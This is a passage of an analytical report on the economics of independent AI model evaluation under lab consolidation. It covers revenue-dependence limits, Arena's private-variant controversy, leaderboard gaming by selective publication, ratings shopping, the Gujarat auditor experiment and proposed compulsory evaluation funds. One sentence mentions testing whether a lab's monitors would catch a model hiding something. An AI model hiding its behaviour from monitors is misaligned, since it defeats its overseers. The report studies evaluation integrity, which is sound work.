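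The eight labs each spend $9 million a year on 60 outside tests at $150,000 each. If an in-house operation of the same quality cost $15 million a year however many tests it ran, none of them would build one. With only two labs left, under the contest model, each would spend about 2.3 times as much, or $20.6 million, and could save more than $5 million by building its own. An evaluator could keep their business only by charging each lab less than $15 million for the year's testing. Revenue from the two labs would then be at most $30 million, compared with $41 million if they had no alternative. It would have fallen 58% from the original $72 million, instead of 43%.

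The $15 million figure is invented, and labs would pay extra for an outside result they can advertise. Sacra concludes that Arena is strongest as a neutral judge between vendors, since no lab can credibly do that itself. So labs are more likely to stop buying tests that help them choose a checkpoint than tests whose results they want to show customers.

### When a lab takes over a testing firm

A lab can also hire away an evaluation company's staff. In April 2025 OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which made evaluation tools, and Context.ai wound down its products. That August Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses test and manage their prompts. Humanloop closed its platform the next month, and its customers had to move their work elsewhere.

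OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose open-source tool lets developers attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. Promptfoo said the tool would stay open source and that it would continue to support its customers. Some of those customers use the tool to test applications built on Anthropic's or Google's models, so even if OpenAI keeps these promises, they will be relying on a competitor of Anthropic and Google for their tests.

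All three companies made testing software, and none of them published a ranking that several labs relied on. Buying Arena would make less sense for a lab, because other labs would probably stop sending Arena their unreleased models, as some cut back their work with Scale AI after Meta bought a large stake in it. A lab might still want the staff or the data. Design Arena has about ten employees, so a lab could hire most of them without buying the company.

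### Limits on income from one client

Auditors in other industries have rules against relying on one client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that firms auditing frontier AI avoid "material revenue dependence" on any client, meaning enough revenue that a reasonable person could see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. Other fields usually put the threshold at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues don't choose a number for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that auditors may find it hard to stay under those limits, and they suggest a higher threshold may be needed.

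The 15% figure appears in the international ethics code for accountants, in IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). IESBA is the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. Its rule is often described as a cap, but it works in stages:

1. If a client of public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion.
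2. If this continues for five years in a row, the firm must stop being the auditor after the fifth opinion.
3. The firm may stay on if there is a compelling public-interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm issues its opinion.

For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the firm has to consider an outside review but doesn't have to resign. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, still listed the five-year rule in its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (March 2024). The British rule is stricter. According to ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, an auditor should not accept or keep a client whose fees are likely to regularly exceed 15% of the auditor's income. For listed clients, extra steps begin above 5%.

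If an evaluator capped each client's share of its income at one of these thresholds, c, then k labs could provide at most k × c of that income. An evaluator that earned all its income from clients paying equal amounts would need at least 1/c clients.

| Limit per client | Most that two labs can provide | Fewest equal clients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 15% | 30% | 7 |
| 30% | 60% | 4 |

With a 15% limit on revenue from any one client, six equal clients aren't enough, because each provides 16.7%. A specialist firm that worked only for the roughly six serious frontier developers would therefore break the limit today, even if none of them merged or failed.

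The accountants' rule would be slow to affect the newest evaluators. Arena had no paid product before September 2025, so it would not have two full years of sales to count until the autumn of 2027. IESBA also gives a lack of viable alternative firms as a possible reason for letting an auditor stay, an exception that AI auditors might use often. If only one lab remained and only a few firms could audit it, the firms that specialised in frontier AI would probably all be over the limit, and a regulator would have to choose between granting exceptions and having no audit.

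#### The disclosure rule in AEF-1

Evaluators have written a lighter rule for themselves, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Arena, Design Arena and Vals AI were not among the founders. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 asks for at least open-ended access to the model, enough computing power for repeated tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

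SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. Every public report discloses whether SecureBio received funding for the assessment, and no payment can depend on the result. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. SecureBio also notes whether any cuts affect its conclusions.

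A report that discloses a lab's payment doesn't show how much the evaluator depends on it, since the same payment might be 2% of the evaluator's income or 60%. Evaluators could easily fix this by publishing the share in bands, such as under 10%, 10% to 30% and over 30%. Disclosure in public reports also doesn't cover private evaluations, which have no public report and provide most of the income at firms like Design Arena.

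### Serving other clients

Brundage and colleagues answer the objection that there are too few labs by pointing out that an audit firm can also serve other AI companies or do non-audit work. IESBA likewise suggests that a firm can reduce its dependence by taking on more clients.

For the same income from labs, a firm needs much more other work when it has fewer of them. Suppose six labs each pay an evaluator $10 million a year, or $60 million together. The firm's total income must be at least $66.7 million to keep each lab within the 15% limit, so it needs at least $6.7 million from other customers. If two labs pay $30 million each instead, the total must be at least $200 million. The firm then needs $140 million from other customers, and at least five of them, because the limit applies to them too. With two equal labs, the firm needs about $2.33 from other customers for every dollar the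 labs pay.

Selling more services to the same lab makes the problem worse, because IESBA counts all the fees a client pays, not just audit fees. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between audits and consulting.

A large general firm would pass any of these limits easily. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total. However, its joint business with Anthropic gives it another reason to please the lab. A specialist such as Apollo Research might fail the same limit while having no other ties to the lab. A revenue limit on its own would therefore favour large consulting firms over the small organisations that know most about dangerous models.

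Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which labs would no longer be the evaluators' customers. A law would require AI companies to pay fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. An evaluator that relied on these contracts would have only one customer, the fund, which would have a great deal of buyer power. But the fund would have no product to sell and nothing to gain from a flattering result, and a lab could not cut off funding to an evaluator it disliked.

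The fund's money would have to come from a legal obligation, because a fund that relies on voluntary contributions still depends on its contributors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has this problem. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that it can't revoke, and trustees have to agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

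## Neutrality when the rated company pays

Labs pay Arena for private tests, and Arena also ranks those labs' models in public. This is a mild form of the issuer-pays model, in which a company pays for its own rating. The name comes from credit ratings, where a company that issues a bond pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Arena and Artificial Analysis don't sell places or scores on their public rankings, but readers still have to trust that a lab's private spending doesn't affect its public score.

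A rating loses its value quickly once people suspect it is for sale. Suppose half of all models are good enough for hospital work, and an honest evaluator passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A hospital that sees a pass can be 90% sure that the model is good. If the evaluator then sells passes to half of the models that fail, it passes 95% of the good models and 55% of the bad ones, and the hospital can be only 63% sure. If every failing model buys a pass, the hospital can be only 50% sure, the same as before the test. Labs with good models then have less reason to pay for the test, because a pass no longer sets them apart. Hospitals can't see how many passes the evaluator sells, so a believable rumour could do as much damage as actual cheating.

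### Private variants on Arena

Arena faced its most detailed accusation of unfairness in April 2025, five months before it had a product to sell. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large labs. They combined records, most of them public, of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unannounced tests, they also collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity.

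The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from university labs. Some of these attributions may be mistaken, because a model can be wrong about who built it. But the collection also missed other specialised rankings, and the researchers thought their counts were low.

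Private variants matter because a model's rating is partly luck. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena accepts, chance gives an evenly matched model's rating a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a lab tested 27 identical copies with 1,000 votes each, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average. A lab that published only that rating would tend to look better than a rival that had tested one equally good model.

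In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary. The researchers worried that a lab could keep whichever copy scored higher by luck and drop the other.

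Singh and colleagues also found that Arena's data went mostly to large labs, with an estimated 20.4% going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. This could give large labs a lasting advantage, since they can train on what Arena's visitors ask and like. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

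Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than other companies' closed models.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena disputed most of these findings. Its best objection was to the claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points. That figure came from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve, and the researchers' choice of width for the curve largely determined the result. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The size of that estimate is plausible, since chance alone would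 lift the best of 50 identical copies by about 14 points at 3,000 votes each.

Eleven points can still matter near the top of the leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model was beating the twentieth in only 58% of battles. Under the Elo formula, that is a 56-point lead, or about 3 points per place if the models were evenly spaced. A model that gained 11 points by luck would therefore rise three or four places and stay there until enough new votes corrected its score, and the launch publicity might be over by then.

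Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, whereas the paper's summary seemed to imply about 9%, a figure that covered only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret raises the researchers' figure to 38.6%. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the training experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. That is fair, although Singh and colleagues reported that results on the two are closely correlated.

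Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that it had published its policy on private tests in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought Arena had avoided the main issue, that a lab could test dozens of models and publish only the best result. Arena said that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

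As new votes come in, the part of a variant's score that came from luck disappears, but any real advantage with Arena's visitors remains. If the true scores of a lab's 27 variants have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best variant is about 20 points above their average, and it keeps that lead after a million votes. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how well visitors' votes measure what people need from a model, since the version visitors like best may not be the one that gives the most accurate answers.

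Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard that was customised to appeal to human voters and wasn't the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. It was willing to embarrass one of the largest labs in public, but at the time it had no paid contract with Meta or anyone else to lose.

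Singh and colleagues had recommended five changes. Arena (2026) had adopted some of them by April of this year.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the lab |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Labs may test several variants, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
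| Remove equal shares of closed and open models | Arena gives reasons why it may remove a model, but sets no shares |
| Show models to voters according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also gone further than it first promised. In its reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the lab had tested more than 10 variants at once. It now marks the score of every model it tested anonymously before release, although the rules no longer give the number of new votes needed. A lab that wants an early score for a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. LMArena's (2025) rules, published in September, the month it began selling tests, also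 mention a public log of changes to the ranking method.

Two of the recommendations that Arena has not adopted, publishing private scores and limiting private variants, would restrict the service it now sells and reduce its revenue. Labs would buy fewer tests if everybody could see the failures, and with a limit of three variants Arena could no longer sell a lab a test of 27. Money isn't the only possible explanation, since Arena defended unlimited testing before it had a paid product.

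### How much a narrow lead is worth

Later studies have focused on how easily chance can change a ranking. Hays and colleagues proved that a developer can raise its chance of coming first by publicly submitting copies of the same model, even if every voter is honest and Arena's statistical method is exactly right. Each copy gets its own votes, so it is another chance to score high by luck. They propose asking each developer to rank its own models. If the votes put those models in a different order, the ones that are out of order all receive the lowest of their scores. Extra copies then give the developer almost no advantage. The proposal would also make the ranking more accurate overall if developers know which of their models are better.

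The method deals with copies on the public list, but the private variants that worried Singh and colleagues never appear there. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many hidden variants a lab could have tried before its published lead stopped counting as evidence. In an ordinary test, a lead counts as evidence if it is more than 1.64 times its standard error. If the lab might have tried 27 variants and nobody knows how similar they were, the lead has to be about 2.9 times its standard error. Nearly identical variants need a smaller correction, because their scores rise and fall together and give the lab fewer chances to score high by luck.

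Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to count as evidence that it was better, even if the lab had tested only one variant. Private testing could change the verdict only for the other three pairs, and one of those leads would stop counting as evidence if the lab had tried three or more variants. So on that leaderboard, private testing was a minor problem compared with publishing an exact order for models that were practically tied.

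A crowd ranking can be just as fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model. The change mattered little, since both models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers chose the two votes that had the most effect. The search rankings they examined were sturdier, but removing 61 of 24,469 votes was still enough to change the top model.

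These findings make trust in Arena more important. If a few votes can decide first place, Arena could help a favoured customer in ways outsiders would struggle to notice, especially because it publishes only part of its data. Nobody has shown that it has done so.

### Scale AI after the Meta deal

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI unit. Scale mainly sold training data to the labs, but it also ranked their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses Scale as its example of an evaluator that keeps its tests private. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a firm that both writes benchmarks and sells services may shape the tests to suit its clients. After the deal, one of the companies Scale could rank also owned part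 of Scale.

The labs mainly worried that Meta would now learn their plans, because they had been giving Scale proprietary data and prototype products so that its workers could prepare training material. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news of the Meta deal, Google was talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI wanted to leave. Scale's contracts allowed Google to move its business quickly.

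Competitors had the capacity to take over. The head of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

Scale may have lost customers for several reasons besides the Meta deal. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale had left confidential material from Meta, Google and xAI in documents that anyone could open. Scale's interim chief executive blamed the layoffs on hiring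 too fast and on changes in demand.

Scale's revenue is a rough measure of the damage. Before the deal, the company had forecast $2 billion for 2025, a figure the Israeli news site Mako (2025) attributes to Bloomberg. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* puts the projection for 2026 at a little over $1 billion and reports dozens of job cuts in the team that serves the labs. But Scale is earning more than it did in 2024, largely from businesses and governments. The Pentagon gave it a $100 million contract in September 2025 and a $500 million contract in May 2026 (Gokmen, 2026). In July, Scale AI (2026) named a new chief executive, with Wang still chairman, and said that its data supported model development at many of the major labs, so not every lab had left.

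A supplier that sells to rivals needs each of them to believe that it won't help the others. Arena sells to competing AI labs and could lose the rest if one of them owned it, which gives it a good reason to stay independent. That reason would disappear if Google were the only lab left, because Arena would then lose no lab customers by belonging to it.

The Pentagon's decision suggests that other buyers care less. The Pentagon was hiring Scale to analyse military data, so it may have had little reason to mind that one AI company owned part of its contractor. A bank choosing between Google's model and Meta's would have more reason to mind, because it would be relying on the evaluator to be fair to both.

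### Labs that check on each other

Rivalry can also help an evaluator collect honest results. Artificial Analysis tells every lab that it uses anonymous accounts to check whether a lab has given it a special version of a model. Its founders told Latent Space that no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results.

With six labs, each gives up its own chance to cheat and is protected from cheating by the other five. If only one lab were left, it would give up the same chance and get no protection in return, so it would have less reason to accept the checks, though it might still do so to reassure its customers. However many labs there are, Artificial Analysis can only check a model through an anonymous account once the public can buy it. Until launch day, a lab could pass off a better model as the one it plans to sell, if it were willing to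 be caught a few days later.

Competitors also check the evaluators. Cohere's researchers spent months examining Arena because they thought its rules were hurting their models. Singh and colleagues believe their early questions helped prompt Arena to publish its testing policy in December 2024. Competitors benefit from finding fault, which may be why the 100-point figure got more prominence than it deserved. But anyone can check claims based on public data, and few people without a stake would have done so much work.

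A simple calculation shows how the number of labs affects an evaluator's temptation to cheat. Suppose n labs pay an evaluator equal fees, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a flattering result. If the evaluator refuses, it loses that lab's fees. If it agrees, there is a probability q that the others find out and leave, taking n − 1 labs' fees with them. Honesty is the more profitable choice if q × (n − 1) is greater than 1, or in other words if

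q > 1 / (n − 1).

With six labs, the evaluator should refuse if the chance of discovery is above 20%, and with three, if it is above 50%. With two, the chance would have to be above 100%, so the evaluator always does at least as well by giving in. In practice, labs may not all leave after a scandal, and many evaluators would refuse on principle.

Customers other than labs can partly make up for a lack of competing labs. If no client provides more than 15% of an evaluator's income, the limit that accountants use, an evaluator that biases a result for one client risks at least 85% of its income to keep at most 15%. It should refuse if the chance of discovery is above 15/85, or about 18%, even if there are only two labs. This works only if the other customers would leave over a biased result, as a bank comparing models probably would.

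### Shopping for the kindest rater

If several evaluators compete for a lab's business, the lab can choose the one that treats it best. The credit-rating industry has a long history of this. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another, and that agencies gave the top rating to securities backed by risky mortgages. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that if Moody's wouldn't give a bank the rating it wanted, the bank could adjust the numbers or take its business to a competitor.

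Published ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp modelled agencies whose ratings are right on average and issuers who get several ratings and publish only the best. Suppose each rating equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the better of two ratings is too high by 0.56s, the best of three by 0.85s and the best of five by 1.16s. Competition among agencies makes the bias larger because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from.

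The bias also depends on s, so shopping can remain unimportant for years. Issuers began paying for ratings in the 1970s, and for years ratings showed no obvious upward bias. The agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so s is small and a second opinion costs the issuer more than it could gain. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated when securities became so complex that honest agencies disagreed about them.

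AI evaluation may be going the same way. Two firms that ask the same multiple-choice questions should get similar scores, but firms that give an agent a day of office work have to choose the tasks, the tools and the judge, so they can reasonably reach different results. Labs already choose which benchmarks to mention in their announcements. They can hide an unflattering private test much more easily than a poor public ranking, because Arena, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis rank released models without needing the lab's approval.

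*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models three problems together: agencies that understate risk to win business, issuers that buy only the best ratings, and some investors who take ratings at face value. The model predicts more ratings inflation in booms than in recessions. It also predicts that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers can shop between them. By that reasoning, Arena's dominance in crowd voting has an advantage for readers, since a lab that dislikes its rank has no equally famous vote to cite instead.

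The evidence from real ratings is mixed. For most of the twentieth century two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American market, and then a third, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. In *Reputation and competition*, Becker and Milbourn compared industries by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. But Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang reexamined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for lasting differences between industries.

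All of this research is about the number of raters, but the main worry for AI evaluators is that the number of labs will fall. If only one lab remained and five firms could audit its safety, the lab would be every firm's most important client and could hire the most lenient one. Labs now compete hard for first place, which gives them a reason to seek a flattering ranking, but a lab without competitors would still want a flattering audit.

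### Publishing every result

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before the agency suggests a rating, and that the law require publication of every rating an agency produces. An agency would then have no reason to inflate a rating to collect its fee, and an issuer couldn't hide bad ratings.

AI evaluators, including Arena and SecureBio, have largely adopted fees that don't depend on the result. Labs and Arena have resisted publishing every result, which is almost the same as the first change that Singh and colleagues recommended. Labs would probably buy fewer tests under that rule, since a lab might not want the public to see 26 failed variants. A compromise would be to publish how many variants a lab tested without naming them or giving their scores. Readers could then apply Yang and Chen's correction to the lead.

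Truong and colleagues suggest another form of openness, in which evaluators keep their questions secret but publish what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. Neither kind of publication depends on there being several labs. If only one were left, customers and regulators could still read about the tests it failed, although the lab might not publish those results unless a law required it.

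### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on what happens when the rated company pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

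Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Auditors under the old system reported many emissions readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, the main air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the repeated measurements showed 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

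The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how often someone checked the work and, later, how much auditors earned for accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the whole package worked, but gives less evidence about which part mattered most. A regulator that copied only the central payment and let labs keep choosing their evaluators couldn't count on the same result.

The auditors became more honest because the regulator had authority over them, not because factories competed. The same rules could apply to a single AI lab. But they only work with several qualified auditors to choose from, which may be harder to arrange in AI because there are few experts and many have worked at the labs. If three of five qualified firms had to step aside because of their ties to a lab, random assignment would be choosing between only two.

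Factory pollution measurements are easier to repeat than some AI evaluations. A second technician can take another sample from the same chimney, and a second evaluator can run the same benchmark. Judging whether a lab's monitors would catch a model that was hiding something is harder to repeat. Two honest teams might disagree, so a regulator that paid for agreement might encourage evaluators to give the expected answer.

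### A compulsory fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for AI that would work much like the Gujarat system. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separate administrator would assign the work and pay for it. Neither labs nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

For each assessment, qualified evaluators would submit a plan and a price. A committee would reject plans that weren't technically good enough, then compare the prices of the rest. If several firms qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would get paid for following the approved plan, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

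Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve would serve the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Another part would help new evaluators get started, which could enlarge the small pool of qualified firms.

The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would combine compulsory fees with independent selection of private evaluators. The existing institutions they use as models each have part of this design. American law makes listed companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Drug companies have paid for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the government does the reviewing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority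 can order an outside review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and sometimes appoints the reviewer.

A fund could survive with very few labs, because the law would set the total they pay. If the work costs $60 million a year, six equal labs would pay $10 million each, and one remaining lab would pay all $60 million. Evaluators would earn the same in both cases, but the single lab would have six times as much to gain from fighting the budget in court or lobbying for a smaller one. Kalkar and colleagues would require payment in advance and have a publicly accountable body approve the budget. They also want businesses that use AI to contribute as the system grows, which would make the fund less dependent on the labs.

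None of this would help Arena much. Legislators can argue that the public needs to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but they would struggle to justify charging labs for a vote on which model writes better cover letters. Arena would still earn its money from the labs it ranks and need enough of them to keep watch on each other.

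## Demand from businesses, governments and law

The last claim in the case for competition is that businesses, governments and insurers would not replace the income evaluators lose when labs disappear. In the earlier example, eight labs spent $72 million a year on outside tests. The shortfall was $31 million to $54 million when two labs survived, and at least $63 million when only one did. Other buyers could afford these sums, so the claim depends on whether they want what evaluators sell, and whether they would still want it with fewer labs to choose from.

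### Businesses choosing a model

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose a bank can't tell which of two models from different labs suits its work better, and the better one would save it $400,000 more a year. Picking at random would get the bank half of that on average, so a reliable test is worth up to $200,000 a year. If the labs merged and sold only one model, the test would be worth nothing because the bank would no longer have two models to choose between.

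The bank also has to decide whether to use AI for the job at all. Suppose a suitable model saves it $1 million, an unsuitable one costs it $3 million in mistakes, and there is a 10% chance that the model is unsuitable. Without a test, the bank gains $600,000 on average by using the model (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $3 million). With a reliable test, it would use only a suitable model and gain $900,000 on average, so the test is worth up to $300,000 even if only one lab exists.

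Vals AI, whose scores are absolute, can sell both kinds of test. Artificial Analysis depends more on the first kind. One of its Pro seats brings in about $5,000 a year, so if only two labs survived, it would have to sell roughly 6,200 to 10,800 more seats to replace the revenue it would lose, while businesses had fewer models to compare.

### Businesses testing their own AI products

A company that has built a product on an AI model has to keep testing it, even if only one lab develops models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to one version of one service in one setting. By their reasoning, a company that uses the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails may need an independent evaluation of the screening but not of the emails. The amount of testing would then depend on the number of risky uses. Kalkar and colleagues cite Stanford's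 2026 AI Index, in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

Companies were slow to start paying for this kind of testing. In spring 2025, The Information published sales data from several startups that sell evaluation software. Weights & Biases, whose tools help developers build AI models, had reached $50 million in annual recurring revenue in December 2024. Only 2%, about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for running and testing AI applications. Other specialists also had modest revenue, although investors were keen on firms such as Braintrust and Patronus.

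Those figures are now more than a year and a half old, and companies have since given AI agents much more to do. OpenAI bought the testing-software company Promptfoo in March 2026, and Vals reported in August that it had doubled its number of customers. Both are signs of demand, but neither shows how much businesses spend. Even if spending has grown many times over, much of it probably goes to software that companies use to test their own products rather than to outside evaluators.

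An outside evaluator also needs information that only the lab holds, such as how it trained the model and what safeguards it added. Kalkar and colleagues describe a state audit of the algorithm used by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. The agency relied on FAST Enterprises, the company that had built the system, for the data, and failed to give the auditors credible, complete and timely information. A business can make cooperation with evaluators a condition of buying only if it has several possible suppliers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the law should require developers to share this information with evaluators.

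### Insurers

Insurers could create demand for outside assessments by charging less to companies whose AI has passed one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a network of inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie say insurers could offer lower premiums for assessed AI, but give no example of an insurer doing so.

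They also warn that AI failures can spread much more widely than a boiler explosion. An insurer that covers 1,000 boilers, each with a separate 1% chance of a $1 million accident in a year, expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. Suppose it instead covers 1,000 companies that all use one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every company $1 million. The insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a fault. If the customers were spread evenly over five labs with unrelated faults, a single fault would cost $200 million.

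Consolidation would therefore give insurers more reason to want the remaining model tested, but also more reason not to insure it. Koivula and Tlaie think clear liability laws have to come first, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm its model does has little reason to buy insurance.

### Governments

Governments already buy from evaluators, but the evaluators rarely publish the amounts. METR's contract with the European AI Office is small, and Epoch AI's work for the same office was worth at least $30,000. The Pentagon's much larger contracts with Scale AI were mainly for work on military data.

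The American agency most likely to buy more outside evaluations is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would still have to approve the money each year. If CAISI received the full amount and spent a third of it (a guess) on outside evaluators, they would earn about $33 million a year, just enough to cover the low end of the gap that would remain if only two labs survived.

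CAISI might spend less than that on outsiders, because governments can run tests themselves. An international network of government AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led the 2025 exercise on AI agents.

The US AI Safety Institute tried a different arrangement with Scale AI. The two would design tests together, and Scale could then test models for developers of any size, who would choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would save governments from building costly testing operations of their own. In its announcement, Scale did not give a contract amount or say who would pay for the tests. If the developers paid, a government programme like this would depend on the number of developers almost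 as much as Arena does.

Like the bank, a government choosing a chatbot for its staff needs alternatives. A government may also want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it doesn't need alternatives for that. It would probably worry more if one lab's model were in use everywhere. But it still needs access to the model, which the lab can refuse unless a law forbids it.

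### What the state laws require

Illinois is the only state that makes AI developers pay for an outside audit. California and New York have similar laws without that requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Each must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.

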